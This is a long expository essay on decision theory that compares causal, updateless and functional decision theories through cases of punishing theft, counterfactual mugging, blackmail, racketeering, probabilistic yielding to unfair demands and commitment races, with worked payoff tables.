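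Alice can take into account neighbours who would punish her for being a punisher. Suppose that Carol steals 100 from anyone who would beat Bob up, leaves everyone else alone, and always gets away. If a fraction *q* of potential thieves are like Carol and the rest are like Bob, punishing Bob is worth −40(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, and letting him go is worth −90(1 − *q*). Punishing is better if fewer than a third of potential thieves are like Carol.

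A reader of Schwarz argued that people like Carol are rare, but that people constantly judge others' characters to decide how far to trust them. Schwarz replied that everyday life looks full of Newcomb problems only if we assume that people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, each other, and punishing those who treat them unfairly.

### Wanting revenge

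An agent may be able to get the benefits of punishing theft without following UDT or FDT. Schwarz points out that blackmailers also tend to avoid CDT agents "with a vengeful streak", and says that if he had to design a successful agent for our world, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to other people. He thinks evolution could have given us such desires instead of a different way of reasoning.

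Suppose Alice is vengeful and gets satisfaction worth 350 from beating up a thief. She loses 300 by punishing Bob, so she gains 50 overall and is following CDT when she punishes him. An updateless Alice gets no satisfaction and punishes him because of her policy. The two may look the same from the outside here, but they act differently in other cases.

| Case | Vengeful CDT agent | Updateless agent |
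|---|---|---|
| Bob steals, and punishing him costs 300 | Punishes | Punishes |
| A stranger steals, who couldn't have predicted her response | Punishes | Lets it go |
| Bob steals, and punishing him was always going to cost 500 | Lets it go | Punishes |
| Omega asks for $100 after tails | Refuses | Pays |

The vengeful Alice weighs the satisfaction of revenge against its cost, whether or not the thief could have predicted what she would do. The updateless Alice cares about revenge only insofar as the policy deters people. With the same chances of theft as before, she is willing to lose up to 800.

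The desire for revenge also has to be the right strength. If the satisfaction were worth 450, a vengeful Alice would be 50 better off after being robbed and taking revenge than if she hadn't been robbed. She might then leave her door open to invite theft, whereas the updateless Alice never wants to be robbed.

Someone could design an agent to desire revenge only on thieves who could have foreseen it, and only when a policy of taking revenge would have been worthwhile. Adding a desire to pay Omega would remove another difference between this agent and an updateless one. An agent whose strongest desire was to follow the best policy would behave like an updateless agent in every case. A reader objected to Schwarz that such changes abandon the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategies, and with it any standard for comparing decision theories. This matters to someone trying to find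 out which theory is right, but less to a designer who only wants an agent that thieves leave alone.

It also makes human behaviour poor evidence for updateless reasoning. People who chase a stranger for stealing a bag are behaving more like the vengeful Alice, since the thief couldn't have known that they would chase him.

### The commitment nobody made

In the pure case, Alice never committed to punishing Bob. A sceptic about counterfactual mugging can raise the same objection to paying Omega. Everyone may agree that you should commit today to paying Omega if it turns up tomorrow. But if Omega has already turned up, the coin has landed tails, and you never made that commitment, it isn't obvious why you should act as though you had.

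The sceptic can add that Newcomb's problem differs from counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, someone who acts as if she had always been committed to taking one box will probably get a million dollars, since the predictor will have expected this. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, she keeps her $100 by acting as if she had never been committed to paying.

Defenders answer that we think about decision theory to guide choices we haven't yet made. While we are thinking about Omega, heads and tails are both still possible, and paying does better on average. If we then refused on seeing tails, we would be abandoning a conclusion we had reached after considering everything relevant, rather than correcting a mistake, because we knew all along that the coin might land that way.

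The sceptic next objects that this argument is circular, because the average that favours paying includes the heads world, and whether that world should count is what is in dispute. Defenders reply that the sceptic's position is circular too. If you judge a way of choosing by how well it does given what you know after the toss, you have already assumed that the heads world shouldn't count. A CDT agent who judged theories by CDT's standard at the moment of choice would approve of CDT, and followers of other theories could use their own standards to approve of their own theories.

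Defenders also question whether an agent could face Omega without ever having thought about similar choices. An agent has to learn how to reason, and may turn down a few such offers before learning that accepting them is the better policy. This is a reasonable account of how someone might acquire an updateless policy. But on this account, refusing once needn't be irrational, and in the pure case Alice faces only one failed threat.

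The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is an attempt to break this deadlock. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 however it lands. Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

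An agent who considers only the world she is in reasons that paying $100 can't affect a prediction about the other side of the coin, so she never pays. She ends up with nothing, though she would have been $9,900 richer in her own world if she had been disposed to pay on both sides. So she can't defend her way of choosing by saying she cares only about what actually happens.

But an agent can pay in this case without giving any weight to worlds that don't exist. She may notice that she would reason the same way on heads and on tails, so her decision to pay is linked to the one that earns her the $10,000. Having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads would weaken this link, since she might then decide differently on each. Even then, someone who always pays gets a net benefit in the actual world and passes Gauthier's test, which Alice still fails. The case is a good argument for choosing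 policies, but not for accepting an uncompensated loss.

A more recent proposal is to classify UDT and FDT as part of a theory of commitment, which studies how we should bind our future selves, rather than as decision theories. On this view, everyone should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment will pay Omega and take the bomb, perhaps in tears, but needn't claim that these acts are rational. She might think of them as loyalty to her earlier self.

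This fits Kavka's and Lewis's view that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. It also removes much of the disagreement with CDT, since CDT agents accept that binding oneself can be worthwhile. But it doesn't settle what Alice should do if she hasn't made the general commitment by the time Bob steals from her.

It is also unclear what making the commitment would involve. Schwarz describes someone who has bound herself as carrying out the plan like an automaton, without making a decision when the time comes. If the general commitment works like that, the question of what Alice should choose after the theft doesn't arise. If it leaves her free to choose, it looks more like the resolution to drink Kavka's toxin, and she still needs a reason to keep it.

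### Choosing a policy afterwards

Barnett considers the objection that agents control only their acts, and that their policies are part of what they are like. Barnett replies that a policy is a list that pairs each problem with an act. If Alice is free to choose what to do about this theft, she is also free to choose which act the list pairs with thefts of this kind. A defender of CDT could agree and still think that the effects of having a policy of punishing are irrelevant to the choice.

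Another objection is that a policy theory is about what sort of person Alice should have been, when she wants to know what to do about Bob. In Barnett's view the theory does address her question, because it ranks the acts open to her now and differs from CDT only in how it ranks them. Whether it ranks them correctly is still in dispute.

An example called Greaves' Gym is harder to answer. A gym membership costs $600 this year and is worth $550 to you. Last year you could have preregistered for a $100 discount, and you don't know whether you did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, which would gain you $50. But if the probability that you preregistered is *p*, joining now is worth 100*p* − 50 on average, so you should join only if *p* is at least a half. If you join because the best plan included joining, but you never preregistered, you lose $50.

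Barnett avoids this result by comparing policies only on the act you are now deciding about. The calculation still includes your uncertainty about what you did last year, and policy-based and ordinary CDT then give the same answer. He argues that if you are unsure what you did, the policy you are choosing doesn't control your past act.

Suppose Alice has followed CDT all her life, but reads the case for UDT on the evening after the theft, finds it convincing, and sets out after Bob. Bob based his guess on the Alice he knew, who would have let him go. Unless he could foresee that being robbed would change her mind about decision theory, what she does that evening makes no difference to what he expected, so even under UDT she should stay at home. Omega is supposed to foresee such changes of mind, but a neighbour probably doesn't.

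Barnett also discusses a case of Parfit's in which an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to make himself irrational. Barnett thinks the man's wild behaviour is rational too, since it belongs to the best available plan. The man still needs the drug, because the robber can't read his policy and has to see that he is out of his mind.

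Barnett goes further and says that a policy theorist who survived without taking the drug would still not write down the robber's number plate, because the best plan included letting the robber escape. This seems wrong on the theory's own terms. If the robber couldn't predict what the theorist would do later, writing down the number couldn't have put the children in more danger. Writing it down would be like punishing the stranger on the train.

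The central objection is that only the actual world matters. Barnett accepts the counterintuitive result and would pay in his own version of counterfactual mugging, but admits he has no compelling argument for paying in that case. He draws support from Parfit's hitchhiker, but under Gauthier's test, someone can pay the driver and still refuse to carry out a failed threat.

### When a guess counts as a prediction

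The policy argument also relies on a distinction between predictions that depend on the agent's procedure and mere correlations. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people rely on mere correlations. For example, a predictor might know only where you come from, and that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. She isn't running anything like your procedure, so an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes. Similarly, if Bob expects a beating only because Alice comes from a village known for its feuds, she should let him go.

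Some defenders accept this. Others suggest that such a guess may depend slightly on her procedure. If a tenth of the villagers learned to reason about thieves from the same stories as Alice, then supposing that she would let Bob go means supposing that they would too, which would slightly change the village's reputation. The change might be too small to affect what Bob does.

MacAskill also imagines a series of predictors that runs from a simple physical process that happens to track people's choices to someone who understands them. At some point in the series, a tiny change would turn a correlation into a prediction, and the FDT agent's choice would suddenly switch. Defenders reply that every theory has points at which a tiny change makes another act better. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, because the benefit of punishing Bob then grows gradually until it exceeds what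 the agent loses by it. If dependence is all or nothing, the benefit jumps and MacAskill's objection stands.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. It computes the negative of each answer if its minus sign means what ours does, but it does the same sums as ours if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. MacAskill thinks that only an arbitrary choice could settle which interpretation is right, and that what an FDT agent should do would be equally arbitrary.

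Barnett's theory avoids this problem by relying only on causal relations. Alice's character existed before the theft. It shaped the behaviour from which Bob formed his opinion of her, and it shapes her response now. If she treats herself as choosing that character, she can count its effects on Bob without deciding whether his brain and hers compute the same function. But she still has to treat something in her past as open to choice, which defenders of CDT reject.

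### If Alice might be a simulation

Even an updateful agent may have a reason to carry out her threat if Bob predicts people by simulating them in detail. As calculated earlier, a CDT agent who cares about the real Alice should punish Bob if she is more than three quarters sure that she is the simulated one.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. If you are simulated, paying earns the real you $10,000, and if you are real, it costs you $100. A CDT agent who cares about the real person should therefore pay if the probability of being simulated is only slightly above 1 in 101. The probability would have to be much higher for Alice, because she has less to gain and more to lose.

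How sure Alice should be that she is real rather than simulated depends on whether she expects to let Bob go. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Bob simulates her once and steals only if the simulated Alice lets him go, and a 10% chance that he steals without simulating anyone. Suppose also that she gives equal weight to every Alice, real or simulated, who would seem to see a theft.

| What Alice expects to do | Average number of simulated Alices who see a theft | Average number of real Alices who see a theft | Chance that she is simulated |
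|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Let it go | 0.9 | 1.0 | 47% |

If Alice expects to punish the theft, she is probably simulated, because thefts from the real Alice are rare, and so she should punish it. If she expects to let it go, she is less likely to be simulated, because the real Alice is always robbed, and so she should let it go. Either expectation gives her reason to act as she expects, and CDT alone may not determine which expectation she should have. A UDT agent compares the two policies, finds that punishing is worth −40 and letting the theft go is worth −100, and punishes.

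Similar reasoning applies to Bomb if the simulated person also seems to see a bomb. Someone sure that she would take the left-hand box should be almost certain that she is simulated, because a real person like her hardly ever sees a bomb there. Someone who expects to take the right-hand box should think she is about as likely to be real as simulated, and should pay the $100.

This argument for following through works only under certain conditions. The simulated Alice must care about the real one. If she cares only about what happens to herself, and Bob will switch off the simulation once she has answered, she has no reason to protect the real Alice's property. The simulation must also be detailed enough that she can't tell it from real life. And if she has proof that she is real, the argument no longer applies to her, whereas an updateless agent would punish Bob anyway.

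Some defenders of FDT try to extend the argument to predictors who don't simulate anyone. One of Schwarz's readers passed on the suggestion that the person being blackmailed might be hypothetical, and that whether she is real depends on whether she pays. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He seems to be right about ordinary predictions. If Bob predicts what Alice will do just by remembering how she treated the last person who cheated her, there is no second Alice who could wonder whether she is the real one.

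## Refusing threats, and telling deterrence from extortion

The reasoning that leads Alice to punish a thief also applies to someone who receives a threat. If extortionists choose their victims by predicting who will pay, refusing can be the best policy, even for a victim who has already received the demand and would lose less by paying.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer can't stop the program that will publish the agent's secret once she has started it. So the agent, unlike Bob with Alice, can't hope that she will drop the threat.

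A CDT agent who receives the blackmail letter pays, as does an agent who follows evidential decision theory, since paying costs $1,000 and publication would cost $1,000,000. Both would have paid beforehand for some way to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without needing to bind herself, because a blackmailer who foresees a refusal sends no letter. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she expects agents who would switch to receive more letters.

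XOR blackmail, another of their cases, has a similar name but involves no threat in the sense used here. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. The letter is good news for people who pay and bad news for people who refuse, but the predictor harms neither. If the probability of termites is *t*, a policy of paying loses 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars more on average than a policy of refusing. An evidential agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The FDT agent refuses here because paying wouldn't get rid of any termites, whereas in mechanical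 blackmail she refuses because a policy of refusing keeps the letters from being sent.

### When refusing is the better policy

Suppose racketeers may threaten to smash Alice's shop windows, which would cost her 100, unless she pays them 10. Let *y* be the probability that they threaten her if her policy is to pay, and *r* the probability if her policy is to refuse. On average she loses 10*y* by paying. If the racketeers carry out every threat she refuses, she loses an average of 100*r* by refusing. Refusing is therefore the better policy if and only if it makes a threat less than a tenth as likely as paying does.

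This is the same inequality as for punishing theft, but Alice is now in the other role. Punishing Bob left her with four times the loss, so it had to cut thefts to less than a quarter. In mechanical blackmail, refusing costs a thousand times as much as paying, which is why the agent refused at an error rate of 0.09% and paid at 0.11%. Once a threat has arrived, an updateful agent in effect sets both *y* and *r* to 1. Paying then always looks better, as it does to Schwarz in his $1 blackmail case.

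The condition is easier to meet if the racketeers sometimes back down. If they carry out only a quarter of their threats, a refusal costs Alice 25 on average, so refusing is the better policy if it makes threats less than two fifths as frequent as paying would. If they carry out fewer than one in ten, she should refuse under CDT too. She may also refuse because paying would encourage others to make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost far more than $10,000 for this reason. To exclude this effect, suppose that nobody else will hear what she did.

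Suppose that every racketeer would threaten a shopkeeper who pays, and that some would threaten her whatever her policy. Refusing fails as a policy if too many would threaten her even when she refuses.

| Share of racketeers who threaten regardless | Refuse | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | −10 |
| 10% | −10 | −10 |
| 30% | −30 | −10 |

Those who threaten her anyway may be angry or misinformed, or they may have committed themselves to ignoring what she would do, in which case their commitment conflicts with hers.

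Refusing also fails if racketeers can't predict what individual shopkeepers will do. Suppose they know only what share of shopkeepers pay, and they lose 5 in time and risk whenever they smash a shop's windows. Threatening everyone is then profitable if more than a third pay. If half the town pays, Alice will receive the same threats whatever she does, so refusing would only raise her loss from 10 to 100. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes resistance to extortion as a public good, which benefits everyone but which each person would rather leave to others. An updateless Alice might still refuse if enough shopkeepers reason as she does. If a quarter of the town would switch from paying to refusing along with her, only a quarter would still pay, and the threats would stop.

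### Ignoring threats altogether

Yudkowsky argues more generally, in a passage quoted in *Game Theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless it faces someone who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. Behaving like a rock is easy, so an agent that is doing worse than one should copy it. Nobody gains by threatening a rock, because it never gives in. Yudkowsky thinks an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats". If rational agents all ignore threats, nobody who understands this has a reason to threaten them, so they should seldom suffer the consequences of ignoring a threat.

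This advice needs limits. A reader of Samin's *How to Give In to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* remarked that someone who ignores "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" will fare badly. Samin agreed and gave rent as a similar example. A landlord who evicts a tenant to let the rooms to someone else is serving his own interests, so his notice is what Schelling calls a warning rather than a threat.

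Another reader imagined a boulder rolling towards your car. You should obviously swerve, although the boulder won't respond to anything you do. But if you yield to anything unresponsive, extortionists have a reason to become unresponsive too, or to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate. Samin answered that an agent should swerve for a boulder that fell by itself, but not for one that somebody rolled at her because he expected drivers to swerve, nor for a person who made himself as unresponsive as a boulder for the same reason. This agrees with the condition for refusing, since a policy of not swerving can reduce the number of boulders only if their being there depends on that policy. Samin's rule also gives extortionists a reason to disguise their boulders as natural ones, and a driver may have about two seconds to tell which kind is coming.

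If Bob follows Yudkowsky's advice, he will ignore Alice's threat to beat up thieves, because carrying it out would leave her worse off and its only use is to influence him. He will then steal. Yet people who accept this kind of decision theory usually want deterrence to work. In Yudkowsky's novel *Planecrash*, people in an unusually rational society think it can be reasonable to spend more than a shirt is worth on hunting down whoever stole it.

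Victims of extortion can use deterrent threats too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows that certain retaliation by a victim has the same effect as changing the payoffs of the original threat. Suppose Alice would respond to smashed windows in a way that makes the racketeer lose 20 and herself lose 10. If he carries out his threat, he then loses 25 instead of 5, and she loses 110 instead of 100. If everyone who refused to pay also retaliated, racketeers who know only what share of shopkeepers pay would need that share to exceed 71%, instead of a third, for threats to be worthwhile. But retaliation deters only racketeers who take threats into account, so proponents need some way to say which threats a sound agent ignores.

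### Where to draw the line

The table applies the three criteria from these discussions to Alice's two threats, a strike, and two legal penalties. "Yes" means that the criterion groups the threat with extortion.

| Threat | Does it harm the target on purpose? | Does complying leave the target worse off than no interaction? | Does it demand more than a fair share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice will beat Bob if he steals | Yes | No | No, if she owns her things fairly |
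| Alice will beat Bob unless he pays her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workers will strike unless their pay rises | Usually | No | Depends on the pay they want |
| The state will jail thieves | Only if jail serves no other purpose | No | No, if people own their things fairly |
| The state will fine people who don't help in an emergency | Yes, unless it wants the money | Yes | Probably not |

Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction have taken a threat to be an act meant to lower someone else's utility. One test is whether the person would do the same thing if the target didn't mind. A company that builds a road through Bob's house because that is the shortest route would build it there even if Bob didn't mind, so by this definition it isn't threatening him, but it would be if it chose the route because he would hate it.

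Both of Alice's threats fail this test, since she would have no reason to beat Bob up if he didn't mind. Workers who have found better jobs would leave whether or not the firm minded, but strikers who mean to come back are giving up wages because the firm will lose money too. Jailing a thief stops him from stealing for a while, so the state has a reason to do it even if he likes jail, but it has no such reason to flog him.

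The criterion separates threats from warnings, but it treats nearly all costly threats alike. Samin seems willing to accept this. He wrote that it makes sense to jail people to prevent further crimes, or to refuse to trade with them, but that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. By this standard, Alice's threat shouldn't work on a smart enough Bob. A reader objected that if people want less crime, becoming more intelligent shouldn't make them worse at using punishment to prevent it.

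**Departure from no interaction.** *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion, retaliation and trade by comparison with a default. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to make the other party worse off than the default unless he gets something. Retaliation hurts both parties, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act.

Whether a threat counts as extortion then depends on the default. One option is to use what would have happened if Alice and Bob had never had any dealings. Both would then get 0. Bob still gets 0 if he obeys the deterrent threat, but less than 0 if he pays the extortionate one. This works better than one definition that *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers, which is what someone would do if they were just maximising their own utility. By that definition, Bob would steal by default, so Alice's deterrent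 threat would count as extorting 100 from him. The choice of default matters for strikes too. A strike only returns the firm and its workers to where they would be without each other, but if the default is last year's contract, it makes both worse off.

Laws that require people to help in an emergency are a harder case. A selfish bystander would have walked past, so the law leaves him worse off whether he helps or pays the fine. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that this is technically extortion, but that people accept such laws because they benefit the average person. It suggests that the test may be whether a practice leaves the average agent better off than without it. Alice's threat doesn't clearly pass that test. In the earlier calculation for someone equally likely to be the owner or the thief, punishing theft makes people better off on average only if victims lose more than 200.

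People can also disagree about the default. If Alice believes the bicycle in her shed is hers and Bob believes it is his, he will regard his demand for it as retaliation for an earlier theft, and she will regard it as extortion.

**Departure from a fair division.** The ultimatum game shows why payoffs alone can't separate extortion from bargaining. A proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder, and they split it that way if she accepts and get nothing if she refuses. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, uses the game to represent trades in which neither side has anyone else to deal with, such as the sale of the only used car in town to the only person who wants one.

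Now suppose a highwayman stops a merchant carrying silk worth $10 and will burn it all unless she gives him some. The possible payoffs are the same as in splitting the $10, since they either agree on a split or both end up with nothing. But a fair split of the $10 is presumably $5 each, whereas the highwayman's fair share of the silk is nothing. If the merchant gave half of her remaining silk to every highwayman she met, she would have an eighth of it left after three. We can't explain why the cases differ without mentioning that the silk was hers before he turned up, which brings back the question of the default.

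A responder who says she will reject anything below 5 is also making a costly threat, because she would give up money to make the proposer lose more. The fairness criterion allows this, since the proposer can still get 5. It also allows Alice to deter Bob, though perhaps not if he is starving and she has the only food. If a firm and its workers produce a surplus of 10 an hour and the firm offers 3, the criterion allows the workers to strike for 5 but not for 7.

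This criterion sorts the cases most plausibly, but it needs a standard of fairness that UDT and FDT don't supply. Samin suggests that people might use the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount they would add to the total, taken over every order in which the parties could join. With two people, this splits the gain from working together equally. Suppose that Alice and Bob earn 12 together, and that the work takes effort worth 3 to her and 1 to him. The gain is 8, so each should get 4 more than their effort was worth, which gives Alice 7 and Bob 5. If they divided the 12 in proportion to effort, she would get 9 and he would get 3. Both rules seem reasonable, but someone who follows one would see a demand based on the other as unfair.

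Even if everyone agreed on a criterion for telling deterrence from extortion, Bob would need a reason to respect it. He would do best if Alice expected him to ignore deterrent threats and so stopped making them. His condition for defying her has the same form whether she is deterring or extorting him, and calling her threat fair doesn't change his payoffs. A convention of heeding deterrents and refusing extortion might leave most people better off, but that gives Bob a reason to follow it only if other people's conduct depends on his.

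### Yielding with a reduced probability

In *Planecrash*, Yudkowsky proposed that a target should sometimes accept unfair demands, but just rarely enough that the demander doesn't gain by making them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* works this out for the game with $10. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the responder accepts with probability slightly under 5/7. The proposer's average payoff is then slightly under $7 × 5/7 = $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split.

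| Proposer tries to keep | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | just under 5/6 | just under 5 | about 3.33 |
| 7 | just under 5/7 | just under 5 | about 2.14 |
| 9 | just under 5/9 | just under 5 | about 0.56 |

If the responder accepted a demand for 7 with probability exactly 5/7, the proposer would do equally well by asking for 5 or 7, so she has to accept a little less often. If she subtracts 0.01 from each probability, he averages 4.94 by asking for 6 and 4.93 by asking for 7, so greedier demands do slightly worse.

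One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder should stop at half. She could announce that she will accept with a probability equal to the square of the share she receives. The proposer would then do best by offering her two thirds, which gives him about 1.48 on average and her about 2.96. But she would get 5 from an even split, and a proposer who refuses to reward unfair demands wouldn't offer her two thirds.

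Samin applies the rule to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as fair. If the other driver has committed to going straight, under the rule you swerve 97% of the time. He then averages 1.85, slightly less than the fair result, and you average −3.97 instead of the −100 you would get by never swerving.

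How often a target can yield without encouraging threats depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying them out. If a racketeer gains 10 when Alice pays and loses 5 when he smashes her windows, she can pay just under a third of the time without making threats profitable. She then loses about 70 per threat on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. Paying this often is better than always paying if fewer than a seventh of racketeers would threaten her regardless, while always refusing is better than always paying only if fewer than a tenth would.

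The difference is much larger in mechanical blackmail, because publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000. Suppose she cares only about her average gain and can't predict the result of a random device. The agent could then use one to refuse slightly more than one letter in 1,001, and she would still lose money on average by sending them. Each letter would cost the agent about $2,000 on average, so this policy would be better than always paying even if nearly half of all blackmailers wrote regardless. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright, since the target can't work out how often it is safe to yield.

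A critic of *Probabilistic Negotiation* observed that the rule gives a rational proposer no more reason to be fair than a flat refusal of anything below half, and that it may tempt optimists to gamble on an unfair offer. He also imagined a proposer who fixed his offer before hearing about the rule. If the responder's dice roll requires her to reject an offer of 3, she will lose 3 by obeying the rule, and the offer has already been made. She is in the same position as Alice after the theft, so someone who rejects the argument for punishing Bob should reject this rule too.

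The target also has to make her odds known. *Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-hand account by an employee who told his employer he had a 100% chance of staying after the best possible performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got the average rating, rolled a ten-sided die without his boss seeing the roll, and stayed.

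### When the demand is an honest mistake

Yielding some of the time helps because an unfair demand may be a mistake. Suppose the proposer believes that he did more of the work and deserves 7. A responder who always rejected this would leave them both with nothing. Under the probabilistic rule, they fail to agree slightly more than two sevenths of the time. Compared with her always accepting, he loses about 2 on average and she loses about 0.86, so together they waste about 2.86 of the 10. If he had asked for 6, they would have wasted about 1.67.

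The harm can be much worse when rejection means violence. If the other driver in Chicken is going straight because he honestly thinks he has the right of way, you both still die in 3% of such encounters under the rule.

Letting the proposer try again might help, but he could exploit that. Suppose he first tries to keep 9, and offers an even split if the responder refuses. If she applies the rule to each offer separately, he averages 5 + (4/9 × 5), or about 7.2. She can prevent this by refusing every later offer, but sometimes a better offer has an innocent explanation. For example, the proposer may lower the price of his car after failing to sell it elsewhere. Samin suggests rejecting all early offers, bargaining until the other party makes his best one, and only then using the random device. A reader replied that the responder often can't tell new information from a bargaining tactic.

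It is also unclear whether the responder should learn from disagreements. Samin thinks that children playing together may reasonably revise their ideas of fairness as they discover how hard tasks are for other people, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't. If repeated disagreement changes the responder's idea of a fair share, proposers can gain by holding out until it does. But if she never revises it, two honest people who disagree about whether 5 or 7 is fair may lose more than a quarter of their deals for as long as they trade.

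## When both sides choose policies

Alice's policy of refusing to pay works if racketeers adapt to it. But a racketeer can also choose a policy and expect Alice to adapt to his.

Suppose he wants 10 from her and can smash her shop windows, which would cost her 100, as before. Smashing them now costs him 20. He can either never threaten her, or threaten her and carry out the threat if she refuses. She can either yield to threats or refuse them. His payoff comes first:

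| | Alice yields | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens | 10, −10 | −20, −100 |
| He never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The table leaves out bluffing, because Alice would refuse a racketeer she knew to be bluffing.

"Threaten, yield" is a Nash equilibrium because he would lose 10 by dropping the threat, and she would lose another 90 by refusing. "Never threaten, refuse" is also an equilibrium because he would lose 20 by threatening her, and she gets 0 either way. The other two cells aren't equilibria, because he does better by threatening if she yields, and she does better by yielding if he threatens.

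So knowing that both of them choose by policy isn't enough to predict who prevails. The usual ways of choosing between equilibria don't help either. Subgame perfection rules out his threat, because he would do better to walk away once she had refused. Trembling-hand perfection rules out her refusal, because she would do better to yield if he ever threatened her by accident. But both tests also ruled out Alice's plan to punish thieves, so anyone who thinks she should punish Bob has already rejected them.

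The racketeer has to judge how likely Alice is to yield. If he thinks the probability is *y*, his average gain from threatening her is 10*y* − 20(1 − *y*), or 30*y* − 20. This is positive only if *y* is above two thirds.

### How two sensible policies collide

Suppose the racketeer thinks that 80% of shopkeepers yield, but can't tell which ones. A policy of threatening them is then worth 4 on average, so he adopts it. Alice thinks that only 5% of racketeers would threaten her whatever her policy is. As in the earlier example, she then loses 5 on average by refusing and 10 by yielding, so she refuses. When they meet, he loses 20 and she loses 100.

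Both of them could have accurate beliefs. For example, 80% of shopkeepers might yield, and 5% of racketeers might be unable to read individual shopkeepers and so threaten them all. Threats would then earn those racketeers 4 on average, refusing would save Alice 5 on average, and one encounter in a hundred would end with smashed windows. The results can be much worse if their beliefs are wrong. If half of all racketeers would threaten Alice regardless, refusing would lose her 50 on average, though she would still expect to lose only 5 based on her prior.

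DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes what is optimal beforehand from what turns out to be optimal afterwards. Alice and the racketeer would both rather have avoided the fight, but this doesn't show that either chose badly. DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

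An updateful agent on either side would have prevented the damage, Alice by paying once she received the threat, or the racketeer by not carrying it out once she refused. But an agent that updates also gives the other side a reason to stand firm.

They might try to settle the matter by reasoning as if neither yet knew who would be the racketeer. Someone equally likely to be either expects 0 from both "threaten, yield" and "never threaten, refuse", so has no reason to prefer one to the other. If the money were worth 15 to the racketeer and only 10 to Alice, that person would expect 2.5 from "threaten, yield" and prefer it. An earlier prior can therefore favour threats, and the two sides may not agree on how early a prior to use.

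### Commitment races

The racketeer would leave Alice alone if he knew that she had settled on refusing, but she would pay if she knew that he had settled on threatening. So each gains by settling on a policy before learning the other's. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* and argues that it can end in disaster for everyone.

Kokotajlo calls agents bullies and cowards if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other sees her do it. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

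The same danger came up in discussion of McClennen's resolute choosers. A driver might reason as if she chose first and the other driver then responded to her choice. If both drivers reason this way, they collide head-on and die.

Whose policy comes "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments by the time she makes her own, not on when each policy is adopted. Suppose Alice won't open her shop until next year, but the racketeer can already work out that she will refuse to pay. If he plans around this, her policy comes first in this sense, although she hasn't adopted it yet.

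Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. Someone who resolves to follow UDT from now on has in effect bound herself to whatever policy her present prior favours in every situation, including threats she has never thought about. This gives her a reason to resolve early, before she learns what other agents have bound themselves to. But she can't work out everything that follows from her prior, so she may be binding herself to serious mistakes. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to really commit.

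In his main example, two agents each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

These two standards of fairness can conflict when, for example, Alice and Bob have twelve loaves to share. Each loaf is worth the same to whoever eats it, but Bob can eat at most six. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them six loaves each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could get. That is twelve loaves for Alice and six for Bob, so she gets eight and he gets four. If Alice holds out for eight and Bob for six, each thinks the other is using threats to get more than a fair share.

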